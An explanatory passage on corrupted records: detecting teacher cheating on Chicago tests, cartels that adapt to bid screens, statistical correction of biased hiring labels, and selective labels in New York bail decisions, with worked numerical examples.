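Next year's scores did not exist yet, so the choice of classes to retest had to be based on this year's gains and answers. Some classes had suspicious answers but ordinary gains, which could mean that a weak teacher had cheated to hide how little the pupils had learned. The district added four classes after anonymous complaints. For comparison, it also retested classes with large gains and normal answers, and a random selection of others.

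The table gives scores in points, of which a typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

| Group | Classes | Reading: first gain | Reading: change on retest | Maths: first gain | Maths: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, ordinary gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous complaints | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested | not retested |
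| Large gains, normal answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random selection (subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

In reading, the most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress, while the classes with large gains and normal answers lost nothing. Rewarding teachers for reading gains would have favored the suspected cheaters over the good teachers. Yet cheating had little effect on the citywide average. In an early estimate, Jacob and Levitt attributed at most a tenth of Chicago's test-score gains in the 1990s to cheating.

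Pupils knew the retest didn't count, so some of the fall could reflect less effort. The random group lost only 2.3 points, which suggests that this effect was small. Unusually high scores also tend to drop on the next test, even without cheating. The reading comparison does not fully rule out this explanation, because the suspected classes started with larger gains than the good ones. In mathematics the starting gains were almost equal, and the suspected classes still lost about three times as much as the good ones.

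Without the following year's scores, the method was more likely to flag good teachers. In mathematics, the most suspicious classes kept a gain of 19.3 points after the retest, above the city average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt think this is because choosing classes with large gains also included some that had really improved.

The retest also served as a trusted sample for checking the four measures of suspicious answers. Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was the best predictor of a fall in scores. A class in the top 1 per cent on this measure lost about 10 points more than otherwise similar classes, roughly as much as the other three measures predicted together. Identical blocks of answers were a fairly weak predictor, though they look like strong evidence of cheating. The original formula had given all four measures equal weight, and no one could have known from the answer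 sheets alone that this was a mistake.

The district further investigated the 29 classes where scores fell by more than a grade equivalent, checking for erasures and visiting the schools. By late 2002 it had looked into 14 schools and cleared two, according to The Chicago Reporter. The Chicago Maroon reported that six teachers lost their jobs. The district's chief attorney had said earlier that proving a case usually required an eyewitness.

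### What the method misses

Jacob and Levitt tested their method by altering answer sheets themselves. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught it only 4 per cent of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases. Many of these classes would have had poor gains without the cheating, so their inflated scores did not stand out. The estimate that cheating occurred in 4 to 5 per cent of classes is therefore a lower bound. It also leaves out help that doesn't create strange answers, such as extra time. When they simulated a good teacher who raised scores by six questions for half the class, the method wrongly flagged the class 2 per cent of the time.

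The method also works only if most classes are honest, because it compares each class with the rest. If cheating were common, altered sheets would influence the estimates of how pupils normally answer. Some cheating classes would also fall in the middle of the ranking, which would raise the projection for honest classes and hide some of the excess at the top. Cheating may be that common in some places. In Atlanta, a state investigation found evidence of cheating in 44 of 56 schools in 2009, according to The Takeaway's *Education Week* (2013), a radio discussion of the scandal.

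Answer patterns can still be informative when cheating is widespread, if they can be compared with something outside the record. Indonesia's education ministry used similar patterns to score its schools for honesty, and also consulted the schools' past results and outside assessments of their quality. In 2015, a third of the schools scored below its threshold. Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations*, studied what happened when schools moved to computer-based tests, which gave each pupil different questions and sent the answers straight to the ministry. Average scores fell by 6.3 points out of 100 in the first year, and fell more in schools the ministry had flagged.

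### When the recorders know the test

A teacher who knows what signs investigators look for can avoid leaving them. In the simulations, correcting six scattered answers for half the class cut the detection rate to 34 per cent. A more careful teacher could change answers to different questions for each pupil, start with the easy questions and keep the score gains modest.

A preliminary analysis in Education Next suggested that cheating in Chicago declined in 2003, after the retest. Fewer teachers may have cheated, or the same number may have become harder to catch. As with the campus assault reports, the count alone is not enough to tell which.

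Some evidence of this kind of adaptation comes from firms that rig bids for public contracts. Regulators often look for auctions where the bids are suspiciously close together. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) examines about 400 auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, where earlier work had found signs of collusion. The two lowest bids were almost never close. A cartel avoiding the regulators' test would produce this pattern, but the gap is itself suspicious, because a competitive firm whose rivals never bid just above it would raise its price a little and win just as often. Ortner and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, since the gaps could also come from a go-between who coordinates the bids.

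Their theoretical model gives a reason to keep using a test that cheats have learned to pass. If honest firms almost always pass, the test does them little harm, and a cartel may have to give up some profit to pass. In some cases, this loss causes the cartel to break up. By the same reasoning, a teacher who keeps score gains small to avoid suspicion also falsifies the record less.

Chicago later switched to an untimed computer test that adapts its questions to each pupil, so investigators could no longer look for a block of identical answers across a class. The Chicago Board of Education Office of Inspector General's *OIG Performance Review*, which focused on tests from spring 2018, looked instead for unusually long sittings and frequent pauses, and found that very large gains were more common alongside them. Chicago Public Schools replied that the correlation with high gains was only 0.195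 for duration and 0.078 for pauses. But low correlations across all pupils do not rule out cheating by a few teachers. In the earlier Chicago data, score swings and strange answers were also almost unrelated in most classes, and were strongly related only among the most suspicious few per cent.

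## Hiring labels biased against one group

The altered answer sheets in Chicago could be detected because they looked different from honest ones. A hiring manager who marks down qualified applicants from one group may leave no such sign, since an unfair low rating looks like any other low rating. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies what happens when a company trains a program on such ratings. The evaluator need not gain anything from the errors, because prejudice, conscious or not, has the same effect on the record as self-interest.

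The model divides applicants into an advantaged Group A and a disadvantaged Group B. Y* is whether an applicant is qualified, and Y is the evaluator's rating. The evaluator rates Group A correctly but marks each qualified member of Group B as unqualified with a fixed probability, the flip rate ρ₊. The evaluator never rates an unqualified applicant as qualified, so ρ₋ is 0.

Suppose 2,000 people from Group A and 1,000 from Group B apply. Half of each group look promising on paper. Ninety per cent of the promising applicants are qualified, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The evaluator wrongly labels half of Group B's qualified applicants as unqualified.

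| Applicants | Truly qualified | Truly unqualified | Rated qualified | Rated unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, promising | 900 | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| Group A, others | 100 | 900 | 100 | 900 |
| Group B, promising | 450 | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| Group B, others | 50 | 450 | 25 | 475 |

The best rule is to accept the promising applicants in both groups. But only 45 per cent of the promising applicants in Group B have a positive label. Accepting them all contradicts 275 labels and rejecting them all contradicts 225, so a learner that minimises errors on the record rejects them, along with the rest of Group B. It therefore rejects every qualified applicant in the group, although the evaluator mislabelled only half of them. With these numbers, the learner finds the best rule when ρ₊ is below 44 per cent and rejects all of Group B when ρ₊ is above it.

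### The damage in real datasets

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added this kind of bias to seven public datasets. They changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, left the test labels unchanged, and compared what share of each group's positives the model found. The table gives the gap between the groups in percentage points for four of the datasets. The last column measures how well the other features predict a person's group, from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.

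| Prediction and groups | No flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped | Group revealed by features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Disease on chest X-ray, men and women | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Employment, white and other | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0.68 |
| No reoffending, white and Black | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |

If the features reveal who belongs to the group with biased labels, the model can learn a harsher rule for that group alone. Otherwise, the flipped labels harm predictions for both groups. In the employment data, the model found fewer of the positives in both groups, so the small gap between them doesn't mean that the flips did little harm.

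Adding more biased data on the disadvantaged group may not help it. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the group's positive labels, leaving the group out of the training data gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, although most of these differences were within the variation between runs. The original labels may also have been biased, since the researchers controlled only the errors they added.

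### Correcting the loss when the flip rates are known

A learner chooses its rule by minimising a loss, which is a penalty for each prediction that depends on the label. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, change the penalty so that it comes out right on average despite the flips. Write L₁ for the penalty that a prediction deserves if the applicant is qualified, and L₀ for the penalty if not. The corrected penalties, C₁ for a positive label and C₀ for a negative one, must satisfy

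(1 − ρ₊) · C₁ + ρ₊ · C₀ = L₁  and  (1 − ρ₋) · C₀ + ρ₋ · C₁ = L₀

The left-hand sides are the average penalties for a qualified and an unqualified applicant. Solving the two equations gives

C₁ = [(1 − ρ₋) · L₁ − ρ₊ · L₀] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

C₀ = [(1 − ρ₊) · L₀ − ρ₋ · L₁] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

For Group B, ρ₊ is 0.5 and ρ₋ is 0, so C₁ = 2L₁ − L₀ and C₀ = L₀. If each mistake has a loss of 1, rejecting an applicant has a corrected loss of 2 when the label is positive and 0 when it is negative. Accepting an applicant has a corrected loss of −1 when the label is positive and 1 when it is negative. Rejecting all 500 promising applicants therefore gives a total of 225 × 2 = 450, while accepting them gives 275 − 225 = 50, so the learner now accepts them. These totals equal the numbers of true mistakes, since 450 of the 500 are qualified and 50 are not.

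A wrong flip rate matters most for borderline applicants. Minimising the corrected loss amounts to accepting anyone whose chance of a positive label is above

(1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋) / 2

For Group B the correct cut-off is a 25 per cent chance of a positive label. An employer who thinks the flip rate is 20 per cent would set it at 40 per cent. Because the evaluator halves everyone's chance of a positive label, that would exclude anyone less than 80 per cent likely to be qualified. An employer who thinks the flip rate is 80 per cent would set the cut-off at 10 per cent and accept people who are only 20 per cent likely to be qualified. The promising applicants have a 45 per cent chance of a positive label, so both employers would accept them.

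Using one flip rate for the whole company is also a mistake. The evaluator marked down 250 of the 1,500 qualified applicants, or 17 per cent, which gives a cut-off of 42 per cent. To pass it, members of Group B would need an 83 per cent chance of being qualified, while members of Group A would need only 42 per cent. As with the pollution audits, correcting for the average flip rate leaves much of the difference between groups in place.

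Natarajan and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels in standard datasets at random. On a heart disease dataset with 30 per cent of positives and 10 per cent of negatives flipped, it reached 84 per cent accuracy, the best of five methods. With 40 per cent flipped in each class, accuracy fell to 57 per cent, barely better than always guessing the more common class. High flip rates make the correction unreliable because it divides by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, which gets close to zero and magnifies chance variation.

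In another test, the method's accuracy usually changed little when it used flip rates that were wrong by 10 to 40 percentage points. The true rates were equal for both classes. If both guessed rates were wrong in the same direction, the test was easy, because the cut-off depends only on the difference between the rates.

### Estimating the flip rates from the labels

An employer rarely knows the flip rates. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, estimate them from the corrupted labels alone. They train a model to predict each case's chance of a positive label and look at the extremes. If some applicants are certain to be qualified, their chance of a positive label is 1 − ρ₊, and nobody's is higher. If some are certain to be unqualified, theirs is ρ₋, and nobody's is lower. Therefore

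ρ₊ = 1 − highest predicted chance  and  ρ₋ = lowest predicted chance

In the hiring example, no applicant's true label is certain. Predictions for Group B range from 5 to 45 per cent, which gives estimates of 55 per cent for ρ₊ and 5 per cent for ρ₋, instead of the true 50 and 0. The two errors cancel here, so the cut-off stays at 25 per cent, but they wouldn't always.

Menon and colleagues recommend a flexible model, because a simple one can predict chances near 0 or 1 whatever the flip rates are. They also suggest making the predictions on fresh cases and using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the lowest and highest values, which a single odd case can distort. In their tests with artificial flips, the estimates were often good enough. Flipping 20 per cent of positives and 40 per cent of negatives in a spam dataset raised the error rate from 6.5 to 10.8 per cent with estimated flip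 rates, and to 10.3 per cent with the exact ones.

The employer would have to estimate the flip rate from Group B alone. If the employer pools the groups, the highest prediction comes from Group A and doesn't show how the evaluator treats Group B. The method also assumes that the evaluator marks down strong and ordinary candidates equally often. If the evaluator doesn't mark down the obviously strong candidates in Group B, the highest prediction will be close to 1 and the estimated flip rate close to 0, however many other qualified people the evaluator marks down.

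Blum and Stangl point out that the flip rate can also be calculated by assuming that the two groups contain the same share of qualified people. Half of Group A and a quarter of Group B have positive labels, so under this assumption the evaluator must have given negative labels to half of Group B's qualified applicants. But the same labels would fit an unbiased evaluator if only a quarter of Group B were qualified.

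### Measures that survive the flips

Some measures of performance don't require the flip rate. Balanced error is the average of two rates, the share of qualified applicants that a rule rejects and the share of unqualified applicants that it accepts. Menon and colleagues show that

balanced error on the record = (1 − α − β) × true balanced error + (α + β) / 2

where α is the share of positive labels that are wrong and β is the share of negative labels that are wrong. In Group B, α is 0 and β is 250 out of 750, or one third. Accepting the promising applicants has a true balanced error of 10 per cent and a recorded one of 23 per cent. Rejecting everyone scores 50 per cent on both. Since the formula never changes the order of two rules, an employer who minimises balanced error on the record finds the rule with the lowest true balanced error.

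The same formula holds for AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen qualified applicant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unqualified one. Menon and colleagues present evidence that these are essentially the only measures with this property when the corruption can take any form their model allows. Both have to be calculated separately for each group because the flip rates differ between groups.

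However, the employer may not want to minimise balanced error. If only 10 per cent of applicants were qualified, the rule with the lowest balanced error would accept anyone with a better than 10 per cent chance of being qualified. AUC only measures how well the model ranks people, so the employer would still have to choose a cutoff.

Under the formula, flips pull a group's AUC towards 0.5, so AUC can also help detect bias. Ceccon and colleagues use the difference in AUC between groups as part of a measure of label bias. A low AUC in one group is only a warning sign, though, since the features may instead describe that group less well.

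### Giving some labels more weight

Another approach keeps the labels but gives some more weight than others. Group A has equal numbers of positive and negative labels, while Group B has 250 positive and 750 negative. Counting each of Group B's positive labels three times balances its totals too. Group B's promising applicants then have a total weight of 675 for acceptance and 275 against, and its other applicants have 75 for and 475 against, so the learner finds the right rule.

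This simple version, which Blum and Stangl analyse, can fail when some applicants are missing from the record. In their example, a quarter of Group B are qualified and the features identify them perfectly. Of 800 people in the group, 200 are qualified, and 400 of the 600 unqualified people never enter the data. The evaluator gives negative labels to half of the qualified. The record then has 100 positive labels among 400 people, which is the same 25 per cent as in Group A, so reweighting changes nothing. Because the qualified applicants have 100 positive and 100 negative labels, accepting them all produces as many errors on the record as rejecting them all.

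Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derive weights from an assumption about the evaluator. They assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness condition, such as equal shares of positives in each group, and that the evaluator's labels depart from it by a certain amount but are otherwise as close to the true labels as possible. They measure closeness by the KL divergence, which is also used in RLHF to keep a chatbot close to its starting version.

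With equal shares as the fairness condition, it follows that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Suppose the factor for Group B is 1/11. An applicant with a 90 per cent chance of being qualified has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 9 to 11, or 45 per cent. That matches the hiring example, but the two models disagree about other applicants:

| True chance of being qualified | Chance of a positive label, Blum and Stangl | Chance of a positive label, Jiang and Nachum |
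|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.5% | 90% |
| 90% | 45% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% | 8% |

Jiang and Nachum's assumption fits an evaluator who requires stronger evidence before passing someone from Group B, but not one who rejects every second good application from that group. An evaluator who profits from keeping Group B out has little reason to stay close to the truth.

Their algorithm doesn't need to know the factor in advance. It trains a model and checks how far each group's acceptance rate is from the overall rate. If Group B's rate is too low, the algorithm gives more weight to the group's positive labels and less to its negative ones, then retrains the model. It repeats this for a set number of rounds. The result depends on the fairness condition being true. If the groups really differ in their share of qualified people, the algorithm will introduce its own error.

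Jiang and Nachum tried this on five standard datasets. On census data about income, the departure from equal acceptance rates fell from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2 to 16.5 per cent. They counted errors against the recorded labels, so we can't tell from the rise whether the model moved closer to the truth or further away.

Jiang and Nachum also ran a more informative test, in which the true labels were known. They changed the labels of a random 20 per cent of the training images in a set of handwritten digits to 2. A model trained on these labels got 88.2 per cent of the test images right, compared with 96.2 per cent after reweighting and 97.9 per cent for a model trained on the true labels. They helped the algorithm by specifying that 10 per cent of the digits should be 2s. But the method recovered most of the lost accuracy even though the errors violated their assumption,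 under which nobody would label an unmistakable 7 as a 2.

### Requiring equal opportunity

Blum and Stangl's main result concerns a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires a rule to accept the same share of qualified applicants from each group:

P(accept | qualified, Group A) = P(accept | qualified, Group B)

The employer has to check this on the recorded labels, some of which are wrong for Group B. Even so, Blum and Stangl prove that under certain conditions, among the rules that satisfy the constraint, the one with the fewest errors on the recorded labels is the best rule for the true labels. The employer doesn't need to know or estimate the flip rate.

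The proof starts by showing that the best rule passes the check. The rule accepts 90 per cent of the people with positive labels in each group, 900 of 1,000 in Group A and 225 of 250 in Group B. The evaluator removed half of the positive labels from both the promising applicants and the others, so the proportion didn't change.

The next step is to rule out the alternatives. Suppose a rule rejects some promising applicants and accepts some of the others. It can swap them back in a proportion that keeps the share of accepted positives the same, and Blum and Stangl show that each swap reduces the number of recorded errors. That leaves rules that are only too strict or only too lenient, and the constraint makes them equally so in both groups. Their errors change in a straight line as they become stricter or more lenient, so the minimum must be at an end of the line. Only three candidates remain:

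- Accepting the promising applicants contradicts 200 labels in Group A and 300 in Group B, for a total of 500.
- Rejecting everyone contradicts 1,000 and 250, for a total of 1,250.
- Accepting everyone contradicts 1,000 and 750, for a total of 1,750.

Rejecting all of Group B still saves 50 recorded errors there, but the constraint means rejecting all of Group A too, which adds 800.

This works only if Group A is large enough. Let r be Group B's share of all applicants and η the error rate of the best rule, which is 10 per cent here. If no applicants are missing from the record, Blum and Stangl's conditions reduce to

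2 · r · ρ₊ · (1 − η) < 1 − 2η

With a flip rate of 50 per cent, the learner chooses the best rule as long as Group B makes up less than 89 per cent of applicants. With a flip rate close to 100 per cent, the limit is 44 per cent. Above the limit, the learner rejects everyone in both groups. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the result to cases where η varies between applicants, as long as it stays below a ceiling that satisfies the same conditions.

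The less obvious assumptions may be harder to meet. The groups must have the same share of promising applicants, and the features must be equally reliable in both. If only 80 per cent of Group B's promising applicants were qualified, and 20 per cent of the others, the best rule would accept 80 per cent of qualified people in Group B and 90 per cent in Group A, so the constraint would exclude it. The evaluator must also mark people down regardless of their features. If the evaluator marked down only promising applicants, Group B's record would have 225 positive labels among the promising applicants and 50 among the others. The best rule would then accept 82 per cent of the people in Group B with positive labels, and the constraint would again exclude it. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and Blum and Stangl ran no experiments.

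Equalized odds is a similar constraint but gives a different result. It also requires the rule to accept the same share of unqualified applicants from each group. This excludes the best rule, which accepts 10 per cent of the applicants recorded as unqualified in Group A but 37 per cent in Group B, because many of those in Group B are actually qualified.

Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates overall. They are right when qualified members of Group B are missing from the data, but rejecting it seems too harsh when the only problem is flipped labels. Flipping labels doesn't change who applied, so the best rule still accepts half of each group, and in the example it beats the alternatives with the same 500 errors. Sharma and Deshpande's analysis supports this, because when nobody is missing, the condition that stops the learner from rejecting everyone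 is the same for both constraints.

Choosing a fairness constraint without knowing how the labels are wrong is therefore risky. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes another way to correct labels, notes that label errors can make some fairness algorithms more biased than ordinary ones.

### Removing suspect labels group by group

Confident learning tries to find and delete wrong labels. It trains a model on part of the data and predicts the chance of a positive label for the rest, rotating the parts until every case has a prediction. A negative label is suspect if the case's prediction is at least as high as the average for cases labeled positive, and a positive label is suspect if the case's prediction is no higher than the average for cases labeled negative.

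In the hiring example, the two averages over all 3,000 applicants are 74 and 19 per cent. The promising members of Group B have predictions of 45 per cent, so none of their negative labels look suspect. But the method deletes the 25 positive labels among Group B's other applicants, all of them correct, which makes the record more biased.

*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) applies the procedure to each group separately. For Group B alone, the averages are 41 and 20 per cent. The procedure now flags the 275 negative labels among promising applicants, 225 of which are wrong. It still deletes the 25 correct positives, but it also deletes 90 per cent of the wrong labels, and a learner trained on the remaining data accepts the promising applicants.

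Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 10,000 cases, in which they flipped 40 per cent of a minority's positive labels. Ordinary confident learning left a larger share of the minority's positives mislabelled than deleting cases at random did. The group-specific version removed many more of these errors.

They also tested both versions on bias they had not added themselves, using posts that might be hate speech. The recorded labels were people's answers to a single question about whether a post was hateful. The better labels came from a measure that combines ratings on eight aspects of a post, such as whether it incites violence, and leaves out inconsistent raters. Among posts about young adults and seniors, the group-specific version found more of the wrong labels than the ordinary one, with similar precision, and left fewer hateful posts labelled as harmless. The better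 labels are still human judgments, so a prejudice shared by most raters could affect both sets.

Finding wrong labels doesn't guarantee a better model. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, tested six correction methods on nine datasets to which they had added bias for or against a group. The method whose labels were closest to the originals produced a model barely different from one trained on the biased labels, possibly because a method that changes very few labels can match most of the originals while leaving the biased ones uncorrected. Another method reduced discrimination the most but made the predictions less accurate.

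Newer methods are faster, though not clearly better at finding errors. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares confident learning with an audit of a finished image classifier. Across 11 settings, the two separated wrong labels from right ones about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.969 and 0.958 (p = 0.21). The audit did better when the errors were asymmetric. It took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while confident learning needed about 23 minutes of computing to train four more models.

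None of these experiments used real hiring decisions. To test a correction on real decisions, an employer would need to know how well the applicants the evaluator marked down would have performed in the job, but most of them were never hired.

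## Bail decisions that hide their own errors

Courts have a similar gap in their records, because nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The records therefore show a judge's mistakes of leniency but not those of strictness. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) studied this gap as a problem for machine learning, with bail as one of its examples. Medical researchers have long known a version of it as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). They can check a diagnosis only for patients whose doctors ordered the definitive test, and doctors don't choose those patients at random.

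*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study of the problem, covers 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. They released 73.6 per cent of the defendants, counting those who posted bail, and 15.2 per cent of those released failed to appear. Y* is whether a defendant would fail to appear if released. The recorded label is blank for the 26.4 per cent who stayed in jail.

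### Why the released are a poor guide to the jailed

A judge sees things the file leaves out, such as how the defendant behaves in the courtroom. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, but 600 come to the hearing with a relative and 400 come alone. If all were released, 10 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second would fail to appear, a total of 220 people, or 22 per cent.

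A strict judge releases the 600 and jails the 400. The record then has 600 outcomes, 60 of them failures, so a model trained on it predicts a 10 per cent risk for everyone with this file. The true risk for the people in jail is 40 per cent. Testing the model on new cases doesn't expose the error, because those cases also come from released defendants.

The error can also make the model rank defendants in the wrong order. Suppose people with another kind of file have a 15 per cent risk, and the judge sees nothing useful about them in the courtroom. The model correctly predicts 15 per cent for them, so it ranks them as riskier than the first group, although they are safer. A court using the model to decide whom to release would start with the riskier group.

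But if having a relative in court made no difference, the 400 would also have a 10 per cent risk and the model would be right. The record would be the same in both cases, as with the honest and captured factory inspectors.

### Comparing judges who hear similar cases

A more lenient judge might have released some of the 400. In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working in the courtroom that day. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same courthouse, in the same month, on the same day of the week, and found no sign that lenient judges got different kinds of defendants. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9 per cent of defendants and the strictest about 61 per cent.

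A method called contraction uses these differences to compare judges with a model. Out of 1,000 defendants, the most lenient judges release about 829, and the next most lenient group releases 763. Contraction starts with the 829, whose outcomes are all on record, and counts the 66 with the highest predicted risk as jailed. Researchers can then compare failures among the remaining 763 with failures among the 763 whom the stricter judges released. This requires no guesses about missing outcomes, because the model only chooses whom to jail from people a judge had released.

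The stricter judges had 9.9 per cent fewer failures to appear than the most lenient ones. Jailing the same number of people by predicted risk would have cut failures by 20.1 per cent. Judges using predicted risk could have achieved the 9.9 per cent cut by jailing 28 more people than the most lenient judges did, instead of 66 more. All 66 could have come from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third of the extra people the stricter judges jailed did. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those they released failed to appear.

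The model's results could reflect the lenient judges' skill. If these judges were unusually good at spotting bad risks in the courtroom, the people they released would be safer than their files suggest. A model trained on their releases would then predict too few failures among the people other judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this and found that the predictions for those people matched the outcomes well.

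Contraction can only test policies stricter than the most lenient judges. It provides no evidence about the 171 defendants in every 1,000 whom even those judges jailed.

### What the simulated gains depend on

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a policy that ranks all defendants by predicted risk and jails those at the top. This policy would release some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers filled in the missing outcomes with those of released defendants who had similar files. This is the step that goes wrong in the example of the 1,000 defendants. The economics journal version (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) reports up to 24.7 per cent fewer failures to appear with the same number of people in jail, or up to 41.9 per cent fewer people in jail with no increase in failures to appear.

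They then tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. Failures to appear still fell by roughly 14 per cent, about 58 per cent of the first gain, or the number of people in jail fell by roughly 19 per cent, about 44 per cent of the second. Much of the gain remains because it comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges released, and whose outcomes are therefore known. All these figures assume that judges would follow the model every time.

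Another result suggests that what judges see in the courtroom often misleads them. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant, using only the file and not data on who failed to appear. They repeated the contraction exercise, this time jailing the defendants whom the model predicted judges were most likely to jail. This cut failures to appear by 13.4 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for the real judges. Models trained on a single judge's cases also did better than the judges, so the result doesn't come only from pooling many judges' decisions.

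The model of the judge leaves out whatever varies from case to case for reasons outside the file, such as the judge's mood and the defendant's appearance. If these factors mostly helped judges predict, leaving them out would make the decisions worse. The result makes it more plausible that jailed defendants resemble released ones with the same file. But the result is an average, so judges may still have useful private information about some defendants. The model also repeats any mistake a judge makes consistently.

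Judges may also have aims besides getting people to court. A model that reduces failures to appear would be less attractive if it released more violent people or jailed more people from minorities. Kleinberg and colleagues found that ranking defendants by their risk of failing to appear would also have reduced arrests for violent crimes by 15 per cent. Black and Hispanic people would have made up 90.1 per cent of those jailed, compared with 88.9 per cent under the judges. Keeping the number jailed from each group at the judges' level preserved almost all of the gain.

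Judges might care about other things the data don't include, such as whether a defendant would lose a job. As indirect evidence against this, Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which a random half of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges moved their decisions towards the guidelines, which they would have had little reason to do if they were already achieving their aims. However, they may just have deferred to official advice. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law gives judges a narrow task. They warn that the same approach would be a mistake for sentencing, where judges also weigh things like retribution and remorse.

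### Bounds on the missing outcomes

Assuming the worst about every missing outcome is an example of partial identification, in which the data and assumptions leave a range of possible values instead of one. The simplest range needs no assumption about how judges choose. Let p be the share of defendants a judge releases, and let f be the share of all defendants who are released and then fail to appear. If q is the unknown failure rate among the jailed,

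true failure rate = f + (1 − p) · q

Since q must be between 0 and 1,

f ≤ true failure rate ≤ f + (1 − p)

In the New York data, f is 0.736 × 0.152, or 11.2 per cent, and 1 − p is 26.4 per cent. The true rate is therefore between 11.2 and 37.6 per cent. The range is as wide as the share of defendants in jail, and more cases of the same kind won't narrow it.

Differences between judges can narrow the range. If chance decides who hears each case, every judge's defendants have the same true failure rate, apart from sampling error. The rate must then lie within every judge's range:

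largest f ≤ true failure rate ≤ smallest value of f + (1 − p)

In the example of the 1,000 defendants, the strict judge releases 600 and has 60 failures, which gives a range of 6 to 46 per cent. Suppose a lenient judge with similar defendants releases everyone who came with a relative and half of those who came alone. This judge releases 800 and has 60 + 80 = 140 failures, which gives a range of 14 to 34 per cent. The second range lies inside the first, so it is also the combined range, and it includes the true 22 per cent.

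This is enough to prove that the strict judge's record is misleading. At least 140 of the strict judge's 1,000 defendants would fail to appear, and only 60 of them were released. At least 80 of the 400 people in jail would therefore fail to appear, or 20 per cent, which is double the rate among those released. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 70 per cent.

Judges can also be lenient towards different people. If one releases most young defendants and another releases most first offenders, we can use the more informative judge for each group by calculating the range separately. If two judges' ranges don't overlap, and the gap is too large to be chance, the judges can't have been hearing similar cases.

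### From a range to a single number

Stronger assumptions can turn the range into one number. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) imagines a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, so that hardly any outcomes are missing. No such judge exists, so the paper compares failure rates among defendants released by stricter and more lenient judges, and extends the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent. In the example, the failure rate is 10 per cent for the judge who releases 60 per cent of defendants and 17.5 per cent for the judge who releases 80 per cent. A straight line through these points reaches 25 per cent at full release, fairly close to the true rate of 22 per cent.

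With data from many judges the trend need not be a straight line, but extending it beyond the data is always a guess. The guess can be wrong if lenient judges are also better or worse at predicting. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example from liability cases in which the more severe judges are also more skilled. The judge who finds the most people liable catches 95 per cent of the negligent and wrongly blames 5 per cent of the careful, while the least severe judge catches only 55 per cent of the negligent and wrongly blames 45 per cent of the careful. If bail judges differed like this, part of the trend would reflect skill rather than leniency.

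Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use differences between judges to train a model. Let D be 1 if the judge releases the defendant, Y be 1 if the defendant then fails to appear, and Z stand for the judge. Under their assumptions, the true failure rate for defendants with file x is

Cov(D·Y, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x)

With two judges, this is the difference in failures divided by the difference in releases. The lenient judge in the example has 80 more failures and 200 more releases, which gives a failure rate of 40 per cent for the extra people the lenient judge released. The formula gives the right answer only if the people on whom the judges disagree are, on average, as risky as everyone else with the same file. Here they disagree only about defendants who came alone, so the answer is far too high.

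| Method | What it assumes | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the strict judge's releases | The jailed resemble the released | 10% |
| Train on the lenient judge's releases | The jailed resemble the released | 17.5% |
| Extend the trend to full release | The trend stays straight | 25% |
| Formula for several judges | The judges disagree about typical defendants | 40% |
| Bounds | Cases are assigned at random | 14% to 34% |

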